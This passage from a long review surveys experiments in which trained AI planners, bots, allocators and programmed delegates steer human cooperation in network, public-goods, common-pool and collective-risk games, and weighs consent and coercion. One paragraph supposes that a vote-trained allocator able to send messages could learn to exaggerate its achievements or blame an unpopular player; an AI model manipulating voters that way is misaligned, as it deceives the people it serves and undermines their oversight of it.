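| Changes to a random 30% of pairs | 13 | 57.0% |
| Clustering: separate cooperators from defectors, then link cooperators | 11 | 61.2% |
| Trained planner | 13 | 77.7% |

Cooperation averaged 69.5% in the first round across the four conditions. It rose only with the trained planner, whose groups also had high earnings and little inequality. The comparison was not fully randomised, because the groups whose data shaped the simulated players must have played before the planner was ready. A change in who signed up seems unlikely to explain a 35-point gap, though it could explain part of a smaller one.

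### The strategy it learned

The planner recommended 99% of possible new links between cooperators and almost never recommended cutting existing ones. It never recommended linking two defectors and always recommended cutting links between them. As the game went on, it recommended fewer new links between cooperators and defectors and more often recommended cutting existing ones. The average defector received 1.4 recommendations per round to link with a cooperator in the first four rounds and 0.9 in the last four.

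These recommendations produced a well-connected core made up almost entirely of cooperators. Defectors tended to end up at the edge with few neighbours, nearly all of whom cooperated.

To test whether this pattern explained the planner's success, McKee and colleagues wrote a rule that imitated it. The rule used only the two players' latest choices and the round number. For example, the probability that it recommended cutting a link between a cooperator and a defector rose from 4.8% in the first round to 72.2% in the last. In 14 new groups, this "encouragement" rule raised cooperation about as much as the trained planner had. A designer could therefore use the strategy without the neural network that learned it.

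The planner's networks were also unusually dense, so density itself might have raised cooperation. In 12 further groups, the researchers used a rule that produced a similar number of links but ignored who had cooperated, and cooperation fell. In another 13, they made the network as dense as possible, and cooperation fell even faster. Both results fit the earlier finding that people with more neighbours cooperate less. Dense networks seem to support cooperation only when most links are between cooperators.

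### Isolating defectors or placing them among cooperators

The two studies seem to support opposite policies. Helping people leave defectors raised cooperation to 79.4% in the 2020 study. But in the 2023 study, a clustering strategy based on the same idea ended with 61.2% cooperation, well below the level under a planner that kept defectors among cooperators.

| | Shirado and Christakis | McKee and colleagues |
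|---|---|---|
| Groups per condition | 8 | 11 to 14 |
| Rounds | 30 | 15 |
| Cooperation in the first round | 60.4% in groups with offers to cut links to defectors | 69.5% on average across the four conditions |
| Pairs that could change each round, out of 120 | Up to 22 | About 35 with the trained planner |
| Final cooperation with random changes | 68.1% | 57.0% |
| Final cooperation with defectors separated | 79.4% | 61.2% |

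Part of the gap comes from conditions that affected every strategy, since random changes also led to a lower final rate in 2023. Separating defectors therefore beat random changes by 11 points in one study and by 4 in the other, and those advantages are compatible given the number of groups. Random changes may have worked less well in 2023 because of the pace of change. The random planner recommended changes to 36 pairs a round that year, compared with at most 22 in 2020. In Shirado, Fu and colleagues' *Quality Versus Quantity of Social Ties in Experimental Cooperative Networks* (2013), with 1,529 people, cooperation was highest when links could change at an intermediate rate. When links changed too quickly, defectors formed ties with cooperators faster than cooperators could cut them.

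The length of the game also matters, because cutting links thins out a network before cooperators rebuild it, and cooperators in the 2020 study only gradually overtook defectors in earnings. A 15-round game leaves less time for both. The groups in the 2020 study also started 9 points lower, so they had more room to improve.

The clustering strategy also differed somewhat from the 2020 bots. Those bots offered everyone, including defectors, a chance to drop a defector, which helped break up groups of defectors. The trained planner did this too, but the clustering strategy was not designed to. In the 2020 groups with bots, everyone also kept one neighbour that always cooperated, even if every human cut them off, so ostracism was milder than it would have been in a group of only humans.

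Both successful strategies broke up links between defectors and, by the end, separated many cooperators from defectors. They therefore don't divide neatly into isolating defectors and encouraging them. The main difference is that the trained planner was more patient at first, which its training may help explain. McKee and colleagues trained it on simulated players that responded to their current neighbours but could not foresee that they would lose partners by defecting. The planner could not deter these players with the threat of exclusion, so it had to find neighbourhoods in which they would cooperate anyway. Its success with people shows that such neighbourhoods can work, but its training could not show how well a threat would have worked.

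How patience changes people's behaviour is less clear. McKee and colleagues suggest that cooperation spreads from cooperators to neighbouring defectors. This fits poorly with *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks*, which found that selfishness spread in networks where people could change their links, but cooperation did not. Suri and Watts also found no lasting cascade of cooperation in fixed networks. If selfishness spreads more easily than cooperation, separating defectors from each other may matter more than giving them good examples.

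Small neighbourhoods may also help because they make cooperation cheaper. A player with three neighbours pays 15 cents to cooperate, while a player with ten pays 50. A defector at the edge of the network has few neighbours and can start cooperating at little cost.

Incentives may have played a larger part than average earnings suggest. Under the trained planner, defectors never earned less than cooperators on average, and McKee and colleagues concluded that short-term payoffs could only partly explain why people cooperated. But these averages do not show what an individual would have earned by switching. For example, a defector with four cooperating neighbours earns 40 cents a round. Switching to cooperation initially halves this to 20 cents. The planner then recommends links to other cooperators, each worth another 5 cents a round, so four new links make up the loss and any more bring a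 profit. A cooperator with 15 cooperating neighbours earns 75 cents. Players did not know the planner's strategy, but they could have learned from experience that cooperation brought them more partners.

*Prosocial Orientation Alters Network Dynamics and Fosters Cooperation* describes a similar dispute about networks without planners. Selfish people might cooperate strategically to keep profitable partners, or the effect might depend on people who care about others and attract similar partners. Researchers could test the planner the same way, by first measuring players' social value orientation and then checking whether individualistic players also switch.

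Simulations offer some support for mixing cooperators with defectors. In *Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem* (2022), recommending cooperators to everyone moved populations towards cooperation, while matching cooperators with cooperators and defectors with defectors did worse than random recommendations. But the introducing bots used a similar strategy with people in 2020, and it brought no benefit.

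McKee and colleagues' strategy worked twice, once with the trained planner and once with the simple rule, in a total of 27 groups. This is the best evidence for the strategy, but it is weaker evidence that encouragement is better than ostracism in general, because nobody has compared the strategy with the 2020 bots under the same rules and over 30 rounds.

### Who consents when a link is cut?

Players have more choice when an agent suggests changing their links than when a hidden bot acts generously, because they can see the suggestion and reject it. Even so, *Speaking of Opinions*, a review of mathematical models of opinion manipulation, covers adding and removing links to make self-interested agents cooperate. Whether the experiments manipulated people depends on what those people knew and whose choices the suggestions affected.

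Most of the 2020 groups fall short on disclosure because players did not know about the bots or that some of the offers came from them. Players in the visible-bot condition were told this, but not what the bots were trying to achieve. Recommendations from McKee and colleagues' planner did not reveal their aim either. McKee and colleagues suggest that a language model could explain the planner's policy to a group. *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI* (2026) notes that network experiments have mainly relied on simple rule-based bots, so using a language model this way would be new.

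The encouragement rule would be easier to disclose, since it could fit on one page. But players who knew that it was lenient in the early rounds might defect at first and cooperate later. The rule also depends on how many rounds are left, and a fishing community or an online forum has no scheduled last round. A designer would need to adapt the rule, tell players about it, and check whether it still worked.

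Players could refuse any individual recommendation, but they could not opt out of the planner. McKee and colleagues propose an opt-out for future research. In the 2020 study, a cooperator also could not stop a defector from creating a link. Players had no say when someone cut a link to them. People don't normally need permission to stop dealing with somebody who exploits them, so cutting a link without consent is not always wrong. A program that encourages several neighbours to leave the same person is more troubling, because it can bring about an exclusion that none of them planned. A defector in the game lost 10 cents a round for each cooperator who left, but someone excluded from a village credit group could lose their livelihood.

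Exclusion may also affect the wrong people. The bots used only each player's latest choice, so they treated a committed free-rider the same as a conditional cooperator who had stopped cooperating with selfish neighbours. Zhu calls the result a "problem of segregation", in which people who would return cooperation get stuck outside the cooperative community. In Zhu's data, defectors who took longer to decide were more likely to cooperate in the next round, so Zhu proposes using decision times to choose which defectors to link with cooperators. This might make exclusion less arbitrary, but people would have to know that the program was timing them, and a free-rider who knew could wait before clicking.

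Offers to cut links to defectors do well on the criterion of relevant reasons. The player sees that the other person defected, and a cooperator who accepts saves 5 cents a round unless the other person changes. Encouraging cooperators to link with defectors is gentler on defectors but harder to justify on this criterion. The new link costs the cooperator 5 cents a round for as long as the defector keeps defecting. The planner recommends it for the good of the group, but people may reasonably assume that a recommendation is meant to benefit them. An honest recommendation would tell the cooperator about the likely cost and explain that the link might help the other person to change.

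All the participants agreed to join a study, but no group voted to have bots or a planner. McKee and colleagues ask who should direct and fund such systems, and argue that communities must remain able to steer, resist or withdraw from them. The best time for a vote would be before the first round, when nobody knows who will end up at the edge of the network. Members could then decide how long to tolerate defection and how someone who has lost their links can earn them back.

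## Can artificial agents reward, punish or allocate so that people keep contributing?

Cutting links works only where people can choose their partners. Farmers who share an irrigation canal cannot, so a committed free-rider among them will change only if free-riding is no longer worthwhile. The farmers could reward and punish one another, or they could let a program set penalties or decide how much water each farm receives.

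### Rewarding and punishing supposed machines

Punishment among people usually raises contributions, although Alsobay and colleagues found that it often costs a group more than the group gains from it. In *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*, Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025) tested whether sanctions also work on people who believe their partners are machines. They had 1,988 people play a public goods game in fixed groups of four for 20 rounds. Each player received 20 tokens per round, and the pot was multiplied by 1.6. A player who kept all 20 tokens instead of contributing them gained 12. In some conditions, players could pay 4 tokens to add 12 to another member's earnings, or 4 tokens to take 12 away. Losing one reward or receiving one punishment was enough to cancel the gain from free-riding.

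All the players were people, but Makovi and colleagues told some of them that their three partners were machines. This deception separated the effect of that belief from the effect of how real machines play. People often cooperate less with a partner they believe to be a machine, which is called the machine penalty. The study measured it as the difference between what these players gave and what players gave when they knew their partners were human. However, everyone in a group with supposed machines held the same false belief, so each player was also responding to three partners who were giving less. The gap might be smaller with a real machine that kept contributing.

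| What players could see and do | Machine penalty, in tokens out of 20 (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| See only the group's total | 2.4 to 4.0 |
| See what each member gave | 1.5 to 5.8 |
| See this and reward members | 2.2 to 5.9 |
| See this and punish members | 1.0 to 4.2 |
| See this and either reward or punish | −1.5 to 2.3 |

Rewards and punishments each raised contributions, but players contributed less with supposed machines than with humans unless they had both tools. Having both rather than one raised contributions by 1.8 tokens with supposed machines but made no clear difference with humans.

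Makovi and colleagues did not predict this result. They suggest that people who received several rewards from supposed machines tested whether they could give less and still be rewarded, and that the possibility of punishment discouraged such tests. By a rough calculation, the machine penalty was 2.2 tokens smaller with both reward and punishment than with punishment alone, but the margin of error is about 2.5 tokens. The conditions also ran on different days. A designer should wait for a replication before relying on the combination.

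Telling participants that only one or two of their three partners were machines had no visible effect. Mutzner and colleagues similarly found no detectable difference when they called one member of the group an AI.

Players used only 2 to 4 percent of their opportunities to punish, so punishment probably worked mainly as a threat. They rewarded much more often. When only rewards were available, players used 73 percent of their opportunities to reward partners they knew to be human and 47 percent with supposed machines.

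Rewards also raised players' average bonuses to $4.21, compared with $2.95 when players could only see what each member gave. But each reward cost 4 tokens and paid 12, adding 8 new tokens to the game. At the rates above, this subsidy was worth about $1.40 per person, enough to explain the whole increase. A village copying the scheme would need a source for that money.

### When a machine decides the penalty

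In that experiment, people still decided whom to reward or punish. In another laboratory public goods game, a computer could set the penalties. Four players could each give up to 200 points, and anyone who gave less than that had to choose whether a computer or a human observer would set their penalty. In one version, both followed the same published table. Under it, a player who gave nothing gained 100 points by doing so but was penalized 195, a clear net loss.

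When players did not know how severe the penalty would be, those who had fallen far short tended to choose the computer. They generally considered its penalties as fair as the human's. But they rated a human who chose the milder of two penalties higher than a computer that picked it at random, so leniency seems to matter more to people when someone has chosen it.

People may also prefer to have a machine divide money. In *Ruled by robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2024), pairs of participants earned tokens through luck, effort and talent, then chose whether a person or an algorithm would redistribute their earnings. The algorithm based its decisions on those of people in an earlier study. More than 60 percent chose the algorithm, whether or not the human had information that could have led to favouritism. Yet participants were slightly more satisfied with human decisions, even when the division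 was the same. They most disliked divisions that followed no recognisable principle of fairness. An allocator may therefore lose more support by making arbitrary decisions than by being artificial.

Accepting a decision is different from obeying a costly rule. In *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures*, Suri, Gächter and Kube (2026) showed 977 people 20 coins worth 10 cents each, which disappeared at a rate of one per second. Participants could stop the loss at any time, but the rule was to wait for a signal, which came after 12 seconds. Nobody enforced the rule, and breaking it harmed no one. When participants read that ChatGPT had chosen the rule, 64.3 percent obeyed it, compared with 63.9 percent when they read that another participant had chosen it.

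This result is encouraging for anyone who wants people to follow a program's rules. But most participants gave up $1.20 to follow a rule with no purpose, so obedience alone is poor evidence that people have a good reason to accept an allocator's authority. Participants may also have felt that they were obeying the researchers, who presented the rule in both conditions.

### Allocation as a sanction

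A program that controls a shared resource can reward or punish people by giving them more or less of it. *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) studied this in a common-pool resource game. The pool starts with 200 units, its maximum. In each round, an allocator divides units among four players, who each decide how many to return. Returned units grow by 40 percent before going back into the pool. If the pool runs out, the game ends for everyone.

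Suppose each player receives 50 units. If everyone returns 71 percent, about 36 units, growth refills the pool and each player can keep about 14 units every round, but if everyone keeps all 50, they get nothing in later rounds.

The researchers first wrote some simple allocation rules that mixed equal and proportional shares. When the pool holds *R* units, player *i* receives

*w* × *R*/4 + (1 − *w*) × *R* × (player *i*'s last return ÷ the total of all four last returns).

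The weight *w* runs from 0 to 1. At 1, all players receive the same number of units, and at 0, they receive units in proportion to what they returned in the previous round.

Equal sharing encourages free-riding because a player who returns one unit adds 1.4 units to the pool but receives only a quarter of that, 0.35 units, in the next round. Players who return nothing still get a quarter of whatever the others return.

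Proportional sharing solves this problem but can permanently exclude players. As long as the pool is below its maximum, each unit a player returns grows to 1.4 units, all of which go back to that player, so the common pool works like four private savings accounts. But a player who returns only half of each allocation sees it shrink from 50 units to 35, 25 and then 17. A player who returns nothing even once receives nothing in every later round. Players could return only whole units, so anyone whose allocation fell below one unit was also excluded, even if they wanted to cooperate.

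### Training a planner on imitated players

Koster and colleagues then looked for a better rule by training a neural network as a social planner. Like McKee and colleagues, they first built artificial players. According to the preprint *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024), these players learned to imitate people from 537 recorded games. Each player used the latest allocations, the previous returns and the size of the pool to predict what a person would return next.

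The planner practised on four of these players and adjusted its allocations to increase the total units they kept over 40 rounds. This is a better goal than maximising the units they returned to the pool, because people gain nothing from refilling a pool unless they can eventually use it. The researchers did not train the planner to reduce inequality.

In the first experiment with people, 640 participants played in 160 groups, with 40 groups for each allocation rule. Participants did not know that the game would last 40 rounds. The table reports inequality as the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone earns the same and approaches 1 when one person earns almost everything.

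| Allocation rule | Groups with at least one active player at the end | Groups with all four players active at the end | Inequality in earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5% | 5% | About 0.1 |
| Half equal, half proportional | 30% | 30% | About 0.1 |
| Proportional | 60% | 0% | Just under 0.4 |
| Trained planner | 65% | About 36% | Just over 0.2 |

Players kept about 150 percent more in total with the planner than with proportional sharing, which did best among the simple rules. Their earnings were also more equal. Earnings were even more equal under the other two rules, but mainly because everyone earned little.

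Although the planner's earnings were high, only about 55 percent of its surviving games still had all four players. It did not keep significantly more players active than the half-and-half rule, and its pools did not last significantly longer than those under proportional sharing. Its advantage was combining a long-lasting pool with several players who could still use it.

### Short exclusions and a full pool

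The planner often cut off players who returned nothing, but usually for only one to five rounds. It then gave them a relatively generous allocation, which let them start returning units again. Proportional sharing permanently excluded players who returned nothing.

The planner treated free-riders more harshly when the pool was low, giving most of the units to players likely to replenish it. When the pool was nearly full, it shared the units more equally. Koster and colleagues confirmed this by giving the planner false readings of the pool in games with artificial players and observing how its allocations changed.

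They then wrote a rule that imitated this pattern. It uses the earlier formula but sets the weight on equal sharing to

*w* = (*R*/200)²².

The large exponent keeps the rule almost proportional until the pool is nearly full.

| Units in the pool | Weight on equal sharing | Allocation to someone who returned nothing last round |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.00 | 50 units |
| 190 | 0.32 | 15 units |
| 180 | 0.10 | 4 units |
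| 150 | 0.002 | 0.1 units |

Suppose all four players receive 50 units, and three return the sustainable 71 percent while the fourth keeps everything. The pool falls to 150. If the other three now return 80 percent, the free-rider receives almost nothing for two rounds, about 11 units in the third, and 50 again in the fourth, provided the free-rider returned most of the 11.

The free-rider keeps about 53 units in the four rounds before the full allocation resumes. If everyone had returned the sustainable share throughout, each player would have kept 57, so the free-rider loses slightly by defecting. But the three players who rebuilt the pool keep only about 47 each. The sanction makes free-riding unprofitable without compensating the people who repair the damage, so a group might reasonably want a longer exclusion or some repayment.

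### The simple rule with real players

In the second experiment, groups using the simple rule earned about as much as groups with the trained planner, and both earned more than groups with proportional sharing. The simple rule also produced the least inequality. Koster and colleagues then retrained the planner on a larger set of games and tested it and the simple rule with 80 groups each. Groups with the new planner earned more in total, but the simple rule again produced less inequality.

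Players rated the simple rule as fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation, and were more willing to play with it again. However, each group rated only the allocator it had used, and the groups had read different kinds of descriptions. Players with the simple rule had read how allocations depended on the pool and on their returns. Players with the planner had read only that it aimed to help everyone make as much money as possible, because the researchers deliberately kept that description vague. The explanation may therefore account for part of the simple rule's higher ratings. Researchers could measure its effect by withholding it from some groups that use the simple rule.

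Experience with the planner seemed to help. In a fourth experiment, 80 groups played three games in a row, with either the retrained planner or proportional sharing. Earnings rose from the first game to the third with the planner. They fell with proportional sharing, even though those groups had read an accurate explanation that the pool would last indefinitely if everyone kept 29 percent, and that a player who took more might earn more than the others.

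A later simulation, *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, found a similar pattern when players belonged to several overlapping pools. Equal sharing led to almost no cooperation, while proportional sharing kept about half the population cooperating but produced severe inequality. A trained planner brought cooperation close to 100 percent. The best simple substitute had to account for how many connections each player had, which suggests that a rule designed for a single pool may not suit a network. No people took part, so the simulation does not show whether people would accept being treated differently because of their position in the network.

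### Training an allocator to win votes

The pool planner's goal was to maximise total earnings, but a group may care about more than the total. Koster, Balaguer and Summerfield (2022) had earlier trained an allocator to win votes instead, in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*. In each of ten rounds, four players received coins and chose how many to invest in a common fund, which grew by 60 percent. One player received 10 coins a round, and the other three each received between 2 and 10, depending on the group. The allocator then divided the fund among all four players.

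Suppose one player has 10 coins and invests 5, while the other three have 4 each and invest them all. The fund grows from 17 coins to 27.2. Three familiar ideas of fairness divide it differently:

| Rule | Richer player receives | Each poorer player receives |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| In proportion to the amount invested | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| In proportion to the fraction of their coins invested | 3.9 | 7.8 |

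When people played under these rules, investment declined if payouts were shared equally, as in an ordinary public goods game. It rose when payouts depended on the amount invested, because each coin returned 1.6 coins to its investor. When payouts depended on the fraction invested, poorer players learned to invest more, but the richer player did not.

As in the later pool experiment, the researchers trained their allocator on artificial players that imitated people. In pilot games, the best predictor of a person's vote was how much each rule paid relative to that person's starting coins, so the artificial players voted the same way. They trained the allocator to set payouts that won as many of these votes as possible against the rule based on the fraction invested, which was the strongest rival in simulations.

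It arrived at a rule similar to that rival but harsher on free-riders. The rule paid people according to the share of their coins they invested, but returned almost nothing to anyone who invested less than about half.

New groups of people played ten rounds under this rule and ten under a rival rule, in random order, then voted on which to use again. The last two columns of the table combine the votes from all groups with unequal starting coins.

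| Rival | Share of all votes for the AI-designed rule | Poorer players | Richer player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 66.2% | 72% | 44% |
| Proportional to the amount invested | 60.8% | 77% | 22% |
| Proportional to the fraction invested | 54.5% | 50% | 56% |
| AI rule trained on payoff-maximising players | 57.2% | 56% | 71% |
| Human referees | 62.4% | 69% | 45% |

The human referees had trained for about an hour and earned £2 for each vote they won. They tended to reward poorer players too little for investing most of what they had, and were less willing to give the richer player a low payout.

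The rule trained on payoff-maximising players lost for a different reason. In unequal groups, it paid the fund mainly to the three poorer players, who had enough votes to win any election. But the richer player soon stopped investing, which left everyone worse off. Training on simulated players that imitated real people had helped Koster and colleagues find a rule that kept the richer player investing.

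### Is a majority vote consent?

These votes are fairly good evidence of authorisation, because people had experienced both rules and their choice had consequences. The vote also gave minorities more influence than majority rule would have. The software chose the rule for the final four rounds by lottery, with each rule's chance equal to its share of the group's votes, so a player who disagreed with the other three still had a one in four chance of getting their way.

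But people chose only between two rules that the researchers had selected, and they couldn't reject both. They also didn't know that an AI had designed one of them. Koster and colleagues explain in a summary of the work that players knew the allocators only as referees A and B. Players learned how each one worked from their payouts, without an explanation. The vote can therefore show that they preferred the results of one rule, but not that they were willing to let an AI design it.

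An overall majority can hide strong opposition from richer players. The AI-designed rule easily won the overall vote against payouts proportional to the amount invested, although nearly four in five of the richer players in unequal groups voted against it. If adoption had required a clear majority of both richer and poorer players, the AI-designed rule would have beaten only the rule trained on payoff-maximising players.

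The richer players' objection is not especially strong in this game, because they received their extra coins by chance. They could also protect themselves by refusing to invest, because the majority needed their money. A poor minority would not have this leverage. If three large farms voted on how to share water with one small farm, an allocator trained to win votes might learn to neglect the small farm, because the others would hardly miss its contribution.

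Koster and colleagues acknowledge the danger of a "tyranny of the majority" and suggest building protection for minorities into the training goal, much as the law protects certain rights from a vote. For instance, a group could guarantee every member a minimum allocation before the program searches for a popular rule. The researchers present their method as a way to develop policies for people to consider, not as support for government by AI.

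Training on votes could also become manipulative if the program had more ways to influence voters. This allocator could win votes only by changing payouts, which people experienced for themselves. An allocator that also wrote messages could learn to exaggerate its achievements or blame low earnings on an unpopular player. A group relying on such votes would need to prevent the program from campaigning for them.

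### Open sanctions can still be coercive

Allocation by a published rule does well on two of the four autonomy criteria. People know about the influence, and it works by openly changing what each choice earns. The simple pool rule comes closest to this standard, but the description players read left out how sharply allocations changed when the pool was nearly full, so they could not have worked out that someone who returned nothing would receive 50 units from a full pool but only 4 from one that was 10 percent lower. A short table would have let them calculate the consequences before deciding.

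The trained planner does worse because, although players could see its allocations, nobody could tell them exactly what they had to do to avoid exclusion or end it. If a program can achieve similar results with a rule that people understand, there is little reason to impose an opaque one.

The criterion of refusal is harder to satisfy. Players could keep everything they received, but they could not refuse the allocator's authority over the next round, and a player who received nothing had no decision left to make. Exclusion from a game costs a player a small amount of money, but a few weeks without water from a canal could destroy a farmer's crop, so the threat of exclusion would be coercive even if every farmer had read the rule.

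A guaranteed minimum would reduce the coercion, but it might make the sanction less effective. Simulations by Koster and colleagues suggested that the pool had to grow quite large before the rule shared it more equally, because players who returned earlier received too little to take part properly. A group would have to decide how much slower a recovery it would accept to avoid ever cutting anyone off completely.

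Sanctions may penalize people who don't deserve it, so those people also need a way to appeal. The simple rule uses only each player's last return and ignores why it was low. In the pool game, a player who ran out of time once had their return set to wherever the slider was, so a lost connection could look like free-riding. A farmer might likewise miss a payment because of illness or a failed harvest. A program could apply the normal penalty, and a person could hear appeals and decide whether to waive it. People's higher ratings for lenient human judges suggest that they might welcome this arrangement, although nobody has tested it in these games.

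A group's approval of its allocator matters most when members cannot easily leave. Players in the pool game never voted on their allocator, and gave their ratings only after the game. Someone who dislikes an online forum's rules can join another forum, but a farmer may have to sell the farm to escape a canal's allocator. A group like the canal's farmers could try a rule for one season, compare it with the old one, and keep it only if members vote to do so. They should also vote on what the program is meant to maximise, because choosing between the retrained planner and the simple rule meant choosing between higher total earnings and greater equality.

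## What happens when people let an agent contribute for them?

Unlike an allocator, which controls what everyone in a group receives, a delegate controls only the contributions of the person who chose or programmed it. That person picks a rule before the game starts, and the delegate follows it to the end.

### Committing to a rule

Suppose a player in the collective-risk dilemma plans to give 2 units every round, but the other five give only 6 units between them in the first round, 4 fewer than their fair share. A person who sees this may decide that the others are free-riding and stop giving, even though the group could still reach its target if everyone gave an average of just over 2 units from then on. A delegate instructed to give 2 units every round keeps giving, including near the end, when its owner might be tempted to let the others contribute what is still needed.

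The protection depends on the agent's rule, because many rules respond to what others do. For example, a reciprocal agent might give 2 units in the first round and afterwards give 2 only if the other five members gave at least 10 in the previous round. In a group of five such agents and one that never contributes, each reciprocal agent counts only 8 units from the others in the first round, so all five stop and the group ends with 10 of the 120 units it needs. Delegation prevents people from retaliating on impulse, but their agents still carry out any retaliation they planned.

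### Chosen and customised agents

Fernández Domingos and colleagues tested delegation in groups of six with a 90% risk of loss. In one condition, each participant chose one of five agents. Three always gave the same amount (0, 2 or 4 units, respectively), one was reciprocal, and one was a "compensator" that gave only when the others had given no more than 10 units. The agents were labelled with letters, and the instructions did not describe any of them as fair or unfair. In another condition, participants programmed their own agent by setting its opening contribution, a threshold, and what it would give when the others' total was above, equal to or below that threshold. A third condition mixed three people with three agents copied from successful groups in the second condition.

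| Who played | Groups | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| People only | 12 | 66.7% |
| Agents chosen from the list | 15 | 87% |
| Agents that participants customised | 8 | 87.5% |
| Three people and three agents | 16 | 68.8% |

These samples are too small to show that delegation works. In total, 20 of 23 delegating groups succeeded, compared with 8 of 12 all-human groups. If delegation made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in five. The all-human groups came from an earlier experiment by the same team, so differences between participants could also explain part of the gap.

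Participants who chose an agent from the list picked the most generous and the reciprocal agents more often than a model based on the all-human games had predicted, and picked the never-paying agent less often. Of the 48 who programmed their own, 31 percent made an agent that always gave 2, and only 8 percent made one that never paid. Another 41 percent programmed some form of compensation, so that their agent gave more when the others gave less. This is the reverse of conditional cooperation, but it makes sense in a threshold game, where a payment is worth most when the group is falling short. Fernández Domingos and colleagues viewed compensation less favorably because a compensating agent also lets others pay.

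Delegation also made earnings more unequal. For example, if five agents always give 2 units and the sixth always gives 4, the group reaches its target in the ninth round, leaving the generous agent's owner with 4 units and each of the others with 22. In both delegation conditions, most participants said they would rather play for themselves next time, although those who had customised their agent were more willing to delegate again. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, suggests that the unequal earnings may explain this reluctance.

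The mixed groups did no better than all-human groups, although their agents came from groups that had succeeded. People in successful mixed groups more often gave 4 units after the second round than people in successful all-human groups did, but they also more often gave nothing. Only the three agents in each group were committed to a rule, and the three people could still react to disappointment.

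Participants in the mixed groups knew that some members were agents, but most could not tell which. In failed groups, 80 percent said the humans had contributed more, although the agents had given 0.33 percent more. Fernández Domingos and colleagues concluded that people wrongly expect agents to be selfish and blame them for failure. But the 80 percent figure comes from 15 people in five groups, and the contributions were so close that neither answer was far wrong. In successful groups, where the agents gave about 8 percent more, 16 of 33 people said the humans had given more, which is about what guessing would produce.

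### Delegates that miss the target

A larger experiment, reported in *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025), gave a less favourable result. The researchers recruited 460 people online and put them in 115 groups of four. Each player had 40 units, and each group had to contribute 80 in total or face a 50% risk of loss. Some groups could give 0, 2 or 4 units per player in each round, while others could give any whole number from 0 to 4. In 71 groups, participants programmed agents, and in the other 44 they played directly.

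The programs were more detailed than in 2022. Participants chose their agent's opening contribution and what it should give in later rounds for each possible average contribution by the others in the previous round. They also chose a total for the common account at which the agent would switch to a second set of responses.

With three possible contribution amounts, delegating groups contributed significantly more than direct players but were not significantly more likely to reach the target. With five amounts, 91% of direct groups reached the target, compared with about half of delegating groups. Across both versions, 37 of 44 direct groups and 42 of 71 delegating groups succeeded in the first game.

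Delegating groups mainly had trouble hitting the target exactly. Direct players could watch the account and adjust, and many gave more than 2 units in early rounds and less later on. Most agents instead gave a steady amount, whether high, fair or low, so the group's total depended on which agents were grouped together. With three possible amounts, delegating groups overshot the target in the first game, averaging 91.8 units. The agents that participants chose from the list in 2022 automatically stopped contributing once the group reached its target. In the later experiment, people had to program this themselves.

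A good average can hide poor results, because members lose out when their group contributes either more or less than the target. If one group gives 90 units and another gives 70, they average exactly the target of 80, but their members can expect to keep only 14.4 units each on average. Each member would have kept 20 if both groups had hit the target, and could have expected the same if nobody had contributed. It is therefore doubtful that the higher contributions of delegating groups are an improvement at this level of risk.

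Terrucha and colleagues offer several reasons why their results differ from those of 2022. Four people can coordinate more easily than six, and a 50% risk may provoke less anger at free-riders than a 90% risk. The option to give 1 unit also lets less generous players hold back without giving nothing, which may anger others less. Each of these differences would help people who play without an agent. In 2022, a third of the all-human groups failed, so delegation had more room to improve success than in Terrucha and colleagues' game, which 91% of groups solved without it.

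### Correcting the program

After the first game, participants learned that they would play again with the same group, and those who had delegated could reprogram their agents. With three amounts, the delegating groups' average fell from 91.8 to 79.9 units, almost exactly the target. People raised their contributions if their group had failed and lowered them if it had succeeded. Among direct players, groups that had failed gave less in the second game than groups that had succeeded.

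Terrucha and colleagues suggest that delegators treat a failure as a mistake to correct, while direct players take it as a betrayal. This effect would be valuable in a real commons, where people face the same problem every year, and it appeared even though earnings were more unequal in delegating groups than in direct ones. But the evidence has three weaknesses. Only seven direct groups failed the first game, so there is little evidence that such groups give up. Some of the delegators' correction would have happened anyway, because a group that falls short partly by bad luck will tend to do better the next time. Delegators could also see between games how the other members had programmed their agents, while direct players saw only how the others had fared.

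That last difference may matter a great deal. Only 32 of the 284 delegators entered the same contribution for every situation in their agent's first set of responses, so nearly all the agents that gave little would have behaved differently in another group. Their owners had programmed somewhat lower contributions on average, but few had intended to give nothing in every situation. People who could read the programs therefore had a reason to forgive these owners. Researchers could hide the programs from some groups to separate the effect of reading them from the effect of delegating.

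### Choosing the wrong delegate

People can also misunderstand the agent they choose. *Committing to the wrong artificial delegate in a collective-risk dilemma* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2024) models a population whose members play the six-player game at 90% risk and tend to copy those who earn more. People who play directly can make a mistake in any round, while those who delegate can make one only beforehand, by choosing the wrong ready-made agent or entering the wrong value when programming one. The agent then carries out the flawed plan without further mistakes.

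Every kind of error made groups less successful, but errors in direct play usually reduced success the most. Populations that chose ready-made agents succeeded more often than direct players when the probability of error was below about 45 percent. For populations that programmed their agents, the limit was about 16 percent.

Much of this advantage comes from having fewer chances to make a mistake. If each separate decision goes wrong 10 percent of the time, a direct player who makes ten decisions has a 65 percent chance of at least one mistake. The chance is 34 percent for someone who fills in the model's four program settings and 10 percent for someone who makes a single choice from a list. Choosing the wrong agent can spoil all ten rounds, but it happens less often.

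The simulated direct players follow simple strategies that respond only to the previous round. Real people can notice that the account is 4 units short and make up the difference, which is how direct players in the 2025 experiment reached their target precisely. The model predicts that people will delegate more if they can choose ready-made agents than if they must program their own, but participants in 2022 were more willing to delegate again after customising their agents. The model shows that a flawed plan can be better than careless play, but it probably overstates how often people should hand over control.

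### Does the machine matter, or deciding early?

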